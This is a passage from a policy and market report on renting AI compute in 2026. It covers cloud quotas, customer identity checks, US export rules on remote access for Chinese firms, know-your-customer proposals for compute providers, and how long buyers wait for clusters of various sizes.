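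Buyers with enough money can reserve clusters large enough for serious training. Amazon's limit of 2,048 H100s for 182 days allows about 1.3 × 10^25 operations at 40% of peak speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training one model on all those GPUs would require four blocks to work together, but Amazon promises to place GPUs close together only if they are in the same block. A single block allows about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in 182 days, 13 times as many as it would have under the 14-day maximum of 2023.

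## Identity checks and government rules on who may rent

Providers check who a customer is separately from the quotas that limit how much the customer can rent. Most of these checks are the provider's own choice, and someone with a payment card can often pass them in minutes. The law mainly concerns customers from countries under US sanctions or arms embargoes. Until November 2026, it didn't stop a cloud company from renting a thousand H100s to a Chinese firm that needed a US licence to buy even one.

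### What providers ask of customers

To open an account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, a customer gives a name, an email address, a telephone number and a payment card. The provider sends a code to the phone and may place a small temporary charge on the card. It also asks some customers for an identity document, for example when the account looks unusual.

A phone code and a working card don't prove who the customer is, so the provider largely relies on the bank that issued the card to have checked. Most of these checks are meant to limit unpaid bills, and relying on the bank is reasonable for that purpose. A company that wants to pay by invoice usually has to supply its registration details and tax number, and the provider may check its credit.

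Neoclouds that sell long contracts tend to know their customers better. They need each customer to keep paying for a year or more, so they ask for company documents and evidence of funding. They also ask what the GPUs are for, mainly so they can plan the network and storage. A well-funded company with harmful plans could pass these checks, because the seller is trying to find out whether it can pay. Neoclouds that rent by the hour through a website ask for roughly what the hyperscalers do.

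Marketplaces, which take payment in advance, generally ask renters for the least identifying information, and an email address and a payment may be enough. Some accept cryptocurrency, which can remove the link to a bank that has identified the payer. If the payment goes through a regulated exchange, the exchange has normally checked the payer's identity, but the marketplace may not see the result. A "verified" listing usually means that the marketplace has tested the machine or vetted its owner, not that it has checked who rents it.

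Resale makes customers harder to identify. A provider may know which company signed the contract but not who rents the GPUs from that company. SF Compute's exchange is anonymous, so sellers have to rely on SF Compute to know who the buyers are.

Nearly all providers forbid illegal use in their terms. Some also ask about the intended use before they approve a large order, but they seldom check the answer. Most providers don't look at what customers run, partly because customers wouldn't put confidential data and models on machines that the provider inspects.

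Every American provider also has to obey sanctions law. The US Treasury publishes a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with, and the ban also covers any company at least half owned by listed parties. Providers compare customers' names and addresses with the list and block connections from places under broad embargoes. The Treasury can fine a company even if it didn't know its customer was sanctioned. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to settle sanctions and export-control cases over software and services. The problem arose partly because Microsoft had sold through resellers and lacked full information about the final customers.

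Sanctions lists name particular parties, however, and most Chinese technology companies aren't on the Treasury's list. The US government has therefore looked for other ways to control who rents GPUs.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify all their foreign customers. The idea came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs.

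Under the proposal, a provider would first have to determine whether a customer was foreign. It would then collect the customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment method and IP addresses, find out who ultimately owned the account, and verify the customer's identity. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to do the same. The proposal set no minimum size, so it would have covered a foreign student renting one GPU as well as a company renting a thousand.

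The reporting duty was much narrower. A provider would have to tell Commerce about any dealings with a foreign customer that could lead to training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Commerce was to define such models. Until it did, Biden's order covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, on a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that peak in 16-bit operations takes about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

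The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs. The 2021 order remained, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with the identity checks. But in June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to allow or require cloud companies to carry out similar checks, which would have been largely unnecessary if the rule had been in force.

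### Two bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate remote access to chips and other controlled items in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The firm expects that this could add substantially to the compliance work of companies that operate in the cloud. Commerce would have to write rules under the new authority before the bill could stop anyone from renting a GPU.

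The Cloud Security Act is newer and less far along. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced it on 26 June 2026. Press accounts differ on what it would do. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme. The bill would change existing legal limits on what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers so that they could report suspected misuse to Commerce. *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (Ripon Advance, 2026) cites the bill's text as requiring providers to find out whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models.

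The sponsors' statements leave it unclear whether the bill would require identity checks. Gottheimer spoke of giving companies the legal clarity to report bad actors, while Moolenaar said the bill would require them to verify users' identities. The bill may do both. The difference matters to renters because companies would have to change how they open accounts if they had a duty to identify customers, but could carry on as before if they were only permitted to report.

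The bill still had no number at the end of June. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### How Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy

US export controls have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. At first they depended mostly on where a chip was going. In November 2023 the Commerce Department added a test based on where the buyer had its headquarters, so that a Chinese company couldn't avoid the controls by having chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the department confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this test still applied, after a year of doubt about which parts of the earlier rules had survived.

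Renting was different because the chip stayed with its owner. Commerce had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't put its own H100s in a Malaysian data centre could therefore rent someone else's there.

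There were exceptions. In May 2025 Commerce warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that the chips would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of companies from these countries. A rule of 15 January 2026 allowed some AI chips to reach approved users in China and set conditions on cloud providers there. According to the law firm Fenwick, a provider must physically secure the site, and its customers may not pass on models trained with the chips to users whom Commerce doesn't know about. These conditions did not affect most ordinary renting outside China.

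Some companies built a business on this gap. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of passing on the chips themselves.

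### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule to restrict this kind of rental. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public comments on it, until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip sales.

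The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. The US Commerce Department decides each application case by case.

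The supplier or the data centre applies for the licence, not the renter. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the question. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. These checks are close to those in the 2024 proposal but have a narrower purpose.

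The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Japan buys GPUs for Japanese customers and later starts supplying significant capacity to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even if that party had no role in the original sale. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value, although export law often exempts foreign products with little American content.

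The Commerce Department exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their customers, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat. So a Chinese retailer can still rent a large cluster abroad for its recommender system.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The rule defines a significant amount as more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance, or TPP, is the export-control measure of a chip's power. It multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number:

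H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

An H100 has the same TPP with 8-bit numbers, since its speed doubles when the number of bits halves. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 nodes. Renting that many at $2.90 per GPU-hour costs roughly $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year. With newer chips, it takes fewer to reach the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost per day |
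|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | $2.90 | $52,800 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | $6.53 (23 November 2026) | $118,800 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 333 | $8.92 (early December 2026) | $71,300 |

It takes the same number of H200s as H100s to reach the threshold because TPP doesn't measure memory. A company that runs large models can therefore get more out of the same TPP by renting H200s, which have more memory.

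The threshold limits how much capacity a data centre supplies at one time, but not how long a customer uses it. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^22 16-bit operations a day. They would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in Biden's order. So a Chinese company that stays below the threshold can do substantial work, but it can't train a very large model quickly at a single site.

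A cluster of 758 H100s is also less than 1% of the size in Biden's provisional test. That test would have made providers report a few exceptional projects by any foreign customer, while Commerce now wants to decide in advance whether customers from particular countries may rent much smaller clusters.

#### Several customers and linked sites

The rule counts the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked sites that share resources, balance their work and copy data to operate as a whole. If two linked sites each supply 400 H100s to a Chinese company, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies, although neither site would reach the threshold alone. The firm advises operators of several sites to check whether the government might add up their capacity, and suggests that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of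 adding.

Descriptions of the rule differ on whether several customers also count together. Morrison Foerster refers to access for "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests adding up all such customers at a site. Wiley and EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) refer to one entity or company. If a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese firms, the total is 14.2 million TPP, but each firm has only 4.7 million. A careful operator would assume that the total counts until Commerce says otherwise.

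#### The 90-day period

Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold to companies from the listed countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for companies that need Nvidia's next chips, but probably less so for those that already have all the chips they want.

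Operators can't be sure that older arrangements are legally safe. Morrison Foerster writes that Commerce makes significant and contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators of those data centres may have relied on government statements from 2009 and 2014. The May 2026 guidance had been more lenient, letting data centres keep using, until further notice, chips they had received without a required licence.

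#### Are data centres in the United States covered?

The rule probably doesn't cover a Chinese company renting chips in the United States. A licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, and export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. A chip that a US company buys and installs in Virginia involves none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security also describes the rule's purpose as controlling computing power in "foreign data centers". The wording is confusing because the restriction applies to data centres "wherever located", and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) therefore describes it as covering any data centre, anywhere.

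Wiley's reading supports this. The firm writes that the rule considerably narrows the older position that remote access is not an export, but doesn't entirely overturn it. The two bills in Congress are further evidence, since both concern access to American data centres. Congress would have much less reason to give Commerce the authority if the November rule already covered those sites.

Oddly, a Chinese company could apparently rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence but would need one to rent them in Tokyo. Commerce may have left out rentals inside the US because its current authority over exports doesn't cover them, a limit that the Remote Access Security Act would remove. The US government can at least investigate and stop a rental at home more easily than one abroad.

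The table applies the rule to some examples. It assumes that no renter is under sanctions and that the data centre has no other customers from listed countries.

| Renter and GPUs | Licence needed to supply the renter? |
|---|---|
| Chinese company, 1,000 H100s in Japan | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, 1,000 H100s in Japan | Yes |
| Chinese company, 100 H100s in Japan | No, only 1.6 million TPP |
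| Chinese online shop, 1,000 H100s in Japan for product recommendations | No, exempt |
| Chinese company, 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Apparently not |
| French company, 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | No, but the data centre may need one to obtain the chips |

#### Five countries and an advantage for American clouds

The last example falls under a separate part of the rule, which now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Commerce requires this because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly.

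This gives American cloud companies an advantage in those countries. Amazon can add GPUs in Singapore after some paperwork, while a local neocloud has to wait for the Commerce Department to decide. The exemption doesn't cover the limit on remote access, so Amazon would still need a licence to supply a Chinese company above the threshold from its Singapore site. Singapore's government is consulting affected companies, and has said it doesn't condone using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls.

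#### Enforcement and early effects

It is uncertain how strictly the government will enforce the rule, partly because the office that must process the licences and investigate violations may be the one that least wanted it. That office, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it to mean that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained that Commerce stood in the way of action on Megaspeed. However, Commerce has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

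The rule has probably already affected the rental market, since Ornn linked November's dip in rents to GPUs that Chinese customers had given up. A stricter rule on who may rent can free up GPUs for buyers elsewhere, at least until other customers take them. Those buyers may also have to answer more questions about their owners, especially if they have Chinese investors.

### Proposals to check everyone who buys a lot of compute

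The November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters. It would not apply to an American or European company that wanted to train a dangerous model, no matter how many GPUs the company rented. Some researchers have proposed checks based on the quantity of compute instead.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue that the US government should give companies that rent out large amounts of compute duties similar to those of banks, which must establish who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Providers would identify anyone renting more than a threshold amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would learn who was developing the most capable models, perhaps before the models were finished.

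Egan and Heim argue that rental is easier to control than chip sales. A provider can cut off a renter at any time, whereas a government can hardly get a chip back once it has been exported. A provider can also allow a customer 100 GPUs but refuse 10,000, so a government could stop a few large projects without banning a whole country's companies.

A threshold that the government can change is one of the harder parts of the proposed scheme. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through models that it would once have caught. Lowering it to keep up would cover more and more ordinary customers. Compute is also only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained for a harmful purpose may be more dangerous than a large one that translates documents.

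*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea by giving compute providers four roles: protecting models and equipment from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules, for example by cutting off a customer who breaks them. The 2024 Commerce proposal mostly concerned record keeping. Verification goes further because the provider would check whether a customer's description of a job matches what the machines are doing.

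They argue that a provider could do much of this without reading the customer's data. It already knows how many GPUs a customer rents and for how long, which limits how much computation the customer can do. For example, 1,024 H100s running for 90 days can't perform more than 8 × 10^24 16-bit operations, even at peak speed. If the customer had told a regulator that no model would exceed 10^25 operations, the provider could confirm this for that cluster from the bill and the number format used.

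Network traffic and power use can also help distinguish large-scale training from inference (running finished models). Training on a cluster produces regular bursts of traffic, while inference traffic tends to follow users' requests. These signs don't show what a model is for.

#### Cost

Customer checks are expensive for banks, and cloud companies could face similar costs. To limit these costs, Egan and Heim would set the threshold high enough that most customers never reach it. This is convincing for large orders. A month on 760 H100s costs about $1.6 million, so even a $10,000 check would add only 0.6% to the bill. The same check would make no sense for someone spending $50. The 2024 proposal was more open to the objection about cost because it covered every foreign account.

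Delay may matter more to customers than the fee. If a check took two weeks, new customers would mostly be unable to rent large clusters at short notice, but a provider could check regular customers once and let them order freely after that.

#### Privacy

A company's use of compute can reveal its plans, and stored identity documents are a target for thieves. Customers may also fear that the provider, which often sells AI models itself, will learn about a competitor's work. Heim and colleagues accept that confidentiality is a central difficulty, and would rely on the billing and technical information that providers already hold, reserving closer checks for the few jobs large enough to warrant them.

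That only reduces the problem, because someone still has to decide when a provider may give information to the government. Current US law restricts such disclosures, and according to IANS, the Cloud Security Act would change the law for that reason. Customers could predict reporting more easily if providers had to report anything above a published threshold than if they could report whatever looked suspicious.

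#### Orders spread over several providers

A customer could stay below a threshold by splitting rentals among several providers. Banking has the same problem with large cash deposits, so US law requires banks to report them to one government office and forbids customers to split them to avoid a report. Compute providers have no such office. An office that received records from every provider could add up a customer's total, which no single provider can do.

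Training runs poorly on scattered GPUs, which is a partial safeguard, though methods such as DiLoCo weaken it. Scattering hardly affects running finished models, so a high threshold would do little to stop someone, or an AI agent with money, from running many copies of an existing model on small rentals.

#### Business moving abroad

If American cloud providers ask customers for more information, some customers may switch to foreign providers, and the US would lose both the business and the information. Egan and Heim call for international agreement on the scheme, and Heim and colleagues consider this essential. But agreement would take time, and any country that stayed out could attract the customers who most wanted to avoid checks.

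The November rule provides a stronger reply than was available in 2023, because it shows that the United States can attach conditions to the use of American chips in foreign data centres. Foreign providers have reason to comply as long as they depend on Nvidia for new chips. The United States could use the same power to require customer checks on large orders from any country. That power would weaken if Chinese or other chips became good enough to replace Nvidia's. Allied governments might also accept limits on Chinese customers more readily than American checks on their own companies.

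## How much compute a buyer can get in a day, a week and a month

In early December 2026, a buyer who has passed the checks can usually start a single node the same day without a long contract, and find 64 GPUs within days or a few weeks. About 500 GPUs may take up to two months. Above roughly 1,000 GPUs on one fast network, offering more money doesn't reliably shorten the wait. In mid-2024, when the market was looser, that threshold was several thousand GPUs.

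These times are estimates based on prices, booking rules and a few reported searches for GPUs, because providers don't publish how long orders take to fill. It is easier to calculate how much compute an order provides once it is running. The table assumes that H100s run at 40% of peak speed and rent for $2.90 per GPU-hour.

| Order | Rent for a week | Operations in a day | In a week | In 30 days |
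|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs (one node) | $3,900 | 2.7 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 8.2 × 10^21 |
| 64 GPUs | $31,200 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| 512 GPUs | $249,000 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| 4,096 GPUs | $2.0 million | 1.4 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| 32,768 GPUs | $16 million | 1.1 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

Renting 512 GPUs for eight weeks provides as much compute as renting 4,096 for one week, for the same total rent. A buyer who can wait the extra seven weeks can therefore find enough GPUs much more easily.

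### What buyers found in 2026

The most direct evidence is SemiAnalysis's search in spring 2026, when half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none. Most providers also said they had no GPUs of that generation coming off contract. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and by March it was becoming impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time, even on a one-year contract.

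SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many providers it asked, or whether the other half could have supplied all eight nodes. But prices support its account. Customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for spot B200s at Amazon, nearly three times Ornn's B200 price in late April. Buyers could still get small quantities if they paid enough.

The largest buyers had more trouble turning money into compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "tough trades" between projects because it lacked compute, according to *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, gmays's summary of an article on the shortage. Companies such as CoreWeave had raised their minimum contract from one year to three, according to the same summary. A customer who wanted a cluster for a month would have had to find another provider.

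The shortage lasted into the autumn. In September, *CoreWeave's next test* (Vellante, 2026) found from 13 interviews with the company's customers and prospects that scarcity gave CoreWeave a chance to win customers, while performance and cost gave them reasons to stay. The sample is small and includes only people who had already considered CoreWeave.

In November, CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that more than 130,000 of its GPUs would come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 in 2028, and that customers were already competing for them. The headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) overstates his claim, because customers competing for GPUs haven't yet signed for them. Intrator also had reason to reassure investors, who worry about what happens when CoreWeave's contracts end.

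Two weeks later, long contracts were cheaper. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays an article in The Information. Cheah, of Featherless.AI, had just rented B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent. On-demand rents for B200s fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

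The difference probably reflects expectations about 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a JPMorgan estimate from June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A provider that signs a three-year contract has to allow for the extra supply, while next week's rent depends on machines that are already running. A buyer who needs GPUs for only a month has therefore gained little so far from the fall in prices.

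The size of the order and the type of network now matter more than they did in spring. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reported investor Gavin Baker's view that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs couldn't find enough even when they offered more than November's prices. Musk now said that the falling rents for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs applied to those that didn't need fast networking. A customer who wants 2,000 GPUs could therefore face either a shortage or falling rents, depending on whether the GPUs have to work together on one job.

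Both men have a financial interest, Baker as an early investor in Nvidia and Musk as a seller. Neither said how many orders had failed. Musk's comment on small clusters is the more credible part, because SpaceX had just cut its own prices for them.

Some of the supply for small orders comes from start-ups that rented more GPUs than they needed. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, describes one that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business and has begun to resell spare compute. Such companies have idle GPUs between training runs. A gap of a few weeks suits a short-term renter, but the start-up will want the GPUs back for its next run.

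### How much of the supply is open to short rentals

SemiAnalysis says most rental volume is on contracts of at least six months, but doesn't give a percentage. It says deals of four or five years make up a very large share of the neocloud market. AI developers use these deals to rent 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a time.

EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has a backlog of $132.5 billion in contracted revenue it has yet to earn. This gives some idea of how much capacity it has already committed. Its third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion. At that rate, the backlog would take nine years to work through, though CoreWeave is growing fast and will need less time. Runpod and Lambda presumably have a much larger share of their capacity open to new customers.

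JPMorgan's estimates, including 10.1 million for 2025, add up to 26.4 million AI chips shipped in two years, though many are Google's and other companies' own designs rather than Nvidia GPUs. If, for illustration, 1% of them were available for short rentals, that would be 264,000 chips. Spread evenly, that is about 800 for each of the 323 providers that Nanos and colleagues track. So a buyer looking for 4,000 GPUs in one place could fail even in a market with hundreds of thousands for rent.

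A short-term buyer also needs enough of those GPUs to be free at the same time. Suppose a provider keeps 100 nodes for on-demand customers, and each is free 10% of the time, independently of the others. An order for 64 GPUs needs eight nodes, and the chance that at least eight are free at once is 79%. If each node is free only 2% of the time, that chance falls to about 0.1%, though a buyer who needs just one node can still get it 87% of the time.

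Customers often release several nodes together, so a block of eight is more likely to be available than this calculation suggests. Still, when occupancy rises from 90% to 98%, a buyer can find one node almost as easily as before but has almost no chance of finding a small cluster. This helps explain why 64 GPUs were so hard to find in spring while single GPUs were still being rented.

### From one node to tens of thousands of GPUs

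The table shows the likely time between deciding to rent GPUs without a long contract and being able to use them. The times are for a buyer who has the money, has passed any checks and wants all the GPUs on one fast network.

| Order | Mid-2024 | Late 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node | Minutes to hours | Usually the same day | Good for 2024, fair for 2026 |
| 64 GPUs | Hours to days | Days to a few weeks | Fair |
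| About 500 | Days to weeks | Two weeks to two months | Weak, mostly from booking rules |
| Several thousand | Weeks to months | Months, if at all | Weak, and partly from interested parties |
| Tens of thousands | Almost never | Months, from one or two owners | Good on how rare offers are, weak on timing |

**One node** was easy to find in 2024. Cheah counted seven resale markets with H100s at under $2 an hour, and a marketplace machine can start within minutes. The main delay was the quota that large clouds set for new customers. In late 2026 a buyer may need to try several providers, because Vast.ai has few H100 hosts left and some large neoclouds have stopped selling single nodes. A buyer who accepts other chips has more choice. Ornn's index still records completed rentals, so buyers are getting GPUs, but it doesn't show how long they searched.

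**An order for 64 GPUs** was at the small end of what resellers offered in 2024. At the auction prices of that August, a week cost between $11,000 and $22,000. In spring 2026 a buyer had to ask several providers. If half of all providers could fill the order, asking five would give a 97% chance of finding at least one that could. The real chance was lower, because providers tend to run out at the same time and some of those with GPUs left had fewer than 64. Small clusters have become cheaper since then and resellers have returned, so a search should be more likely to succeed in December than in April. That judgement relies on prices, which are an indirect sign of availability.

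The largest clusters that resellers usually offered in 2024 had about 500 GPUs. Amazon's short reservations also covered an order of this size. Cheah's count of teams and clusters suggests that cluster owners needed tenants more than the reverse.

In late 2026 Amazon's Capacity Blocks are still the clearest way to rent this many GPUs. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead, so the upper limit of the estimate is two months. The estimate is wrong if Amazon has no block of 64 machines to offer in that period, and outsiders can't see how often that happens. Baker puts the shortage at 1,024 GPUs and above, which suggests that 512 are somewhat easier to get.

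**Several thousand GPUs** on one network were already scarce in 2024, when most specialist clouds were building smaller clusters. The largest AI developers were leaving clusters of about 8,000 GPUs, which reached the public market in stages, but Cheah doesn't say whether the owners would have rented them out for only a month. In late 2026 a buyer would probably have to wait for a new cluster to open or an existing contract to end, and then outbid customers who offer to rent for years.

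Someone who wants to run many copies of a finished model can rent GPUs from different providers, because the copies don't need a network connecting them. If half of the 77 providers that Nanos and colleagues reviewed could each spare two nodes, the buyer would get about 600 GPUs and have nearly 40 accounts to manage. Booking in advance at Amazon could add up to 2,048 H100s, if Amazon had them. Even then, a buyer would struggle to collect more than a few thousand GPUs within a month or two.

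Tens of thousands of GPUs usually become available at short notice only when an owner gives up a cluster. SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites because of network delays and mismatched chips (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). It rented the whole site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic could get that much compute at once because SpaceX had already built the data centre for its own model, Grok, and couldn't use it as planned.

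The arrangement has since grown. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's payments will reach $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After early 2027, the agreement can end on 90 days' notice. That makes it unusually easy to end for a rental of this size, although the rent for those 90 days comes to $9.3 billion. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029.

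SpaceX is asking about $5 per GPU-hour for the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up, or about $180 million for all of them for 30 days. SpaceX mostly rents on short contracts, so a tenant might get them in early 2027 without a long commitment. This is the only known offer of its size.

### Three training runs

A buyer can choose how many GPUs to spread a training run's computation over. If each GPU-hour costs $2.90 and provides 1.4 × 10^18 operations, runs of three sizes need roughly the following.

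| Operations | GPU-hours | Cost | H100s to finish in a week | In 30 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $2 million | 4,200 | 975 | 325 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $20 million | 42,000 | 9,750 | 3,250 |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $200 million | 418,000 | 97,500 | 32,500 |

These sizes can be compared with past training runs. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters, took about 8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10^25 in 2024. For Grok 3, from early 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26. Runs for the leading models of late 2026 are probably larger, but their developers seldom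 publish the figures.

The formula underestimates the GPU-hours that DeepSeek and Meta reported. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million for its run on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China, where the formula gives 2.3 million. Meta reported 31 million for Llama 3, where the formula gives 27 million. Real runs of this kind may therefore cost 15% to 20% more than the table shows.

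The final run is also only part of the cost. DeepSeek's own estimate of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, in which developers test and compare methods before a release. Baker argues that this work could make total training costs grow faster, and that AI-assisted research may lead to more experiments. But many experiments fit on small clusters, which are easier to rent than the cluster needed for the final run.

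#### The $2 million run

A run of 10^24 operations takes 512 H100s about eight weeks. At August 2024 prices of $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, that would have cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. The buyer might have had to combine several short rentals, saving the model and moving it between clusters.

In late 2026 the buyer could book 64 Amazon machines for eight weeks. At October's rate of $5.97 per GPU-hour, the block would cost $4.1 million and complete 98% of the run. With a wait of up to eight weeks before the start, the model would be ready two to four months after the order. The price is double the table's, but a buyer with $4 million could realistically do it, so money is still the main limit at this size unless the buyer is in a hurry. Finishing in a week would take 4,200 GPUs on one network, which are hard to get at any price.

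#### The $20 million run

To do 10^25 operations in 90 days, a buyer needs about 3,250 H100s. That number is above the size at which Baker reports a shortage and well above the 512 GPUs in Amazon's largest block. One such block would take 19 months to do the work, but Amazon sells blocks for at most six months.

An organisation could book the Amazon maximum of 2,048 H100s and finish the run in about 143 days, for $42 million. It would need four full blocks at the same time, with a fast enough connection between them, and Amazon guarantees neither. Otherwise it would have to find a neocloud with a large cluster free, which would probably want a contract of a year or more. At March's one-year rate of $2.35 per GPU-hour, 3,250 GPUs would cost $67 million for the year, more than three times the price of the compute the run uses. The buyer could use or resell the remaining nine months.

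At this size, a larger budget still improves the buyer's odds, because they can accept Amazon's higher price or pay for a year and use three months. But they also need to find someone with a suitable cluster to rent out.

#### The $200 million run

A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. That is a quarter of the GPUs CoreWeave expects to come off contract in 2027. CoreWeave will get those GPUs back over the whole year, probably from many separate clusters, and customers are already competing for them.

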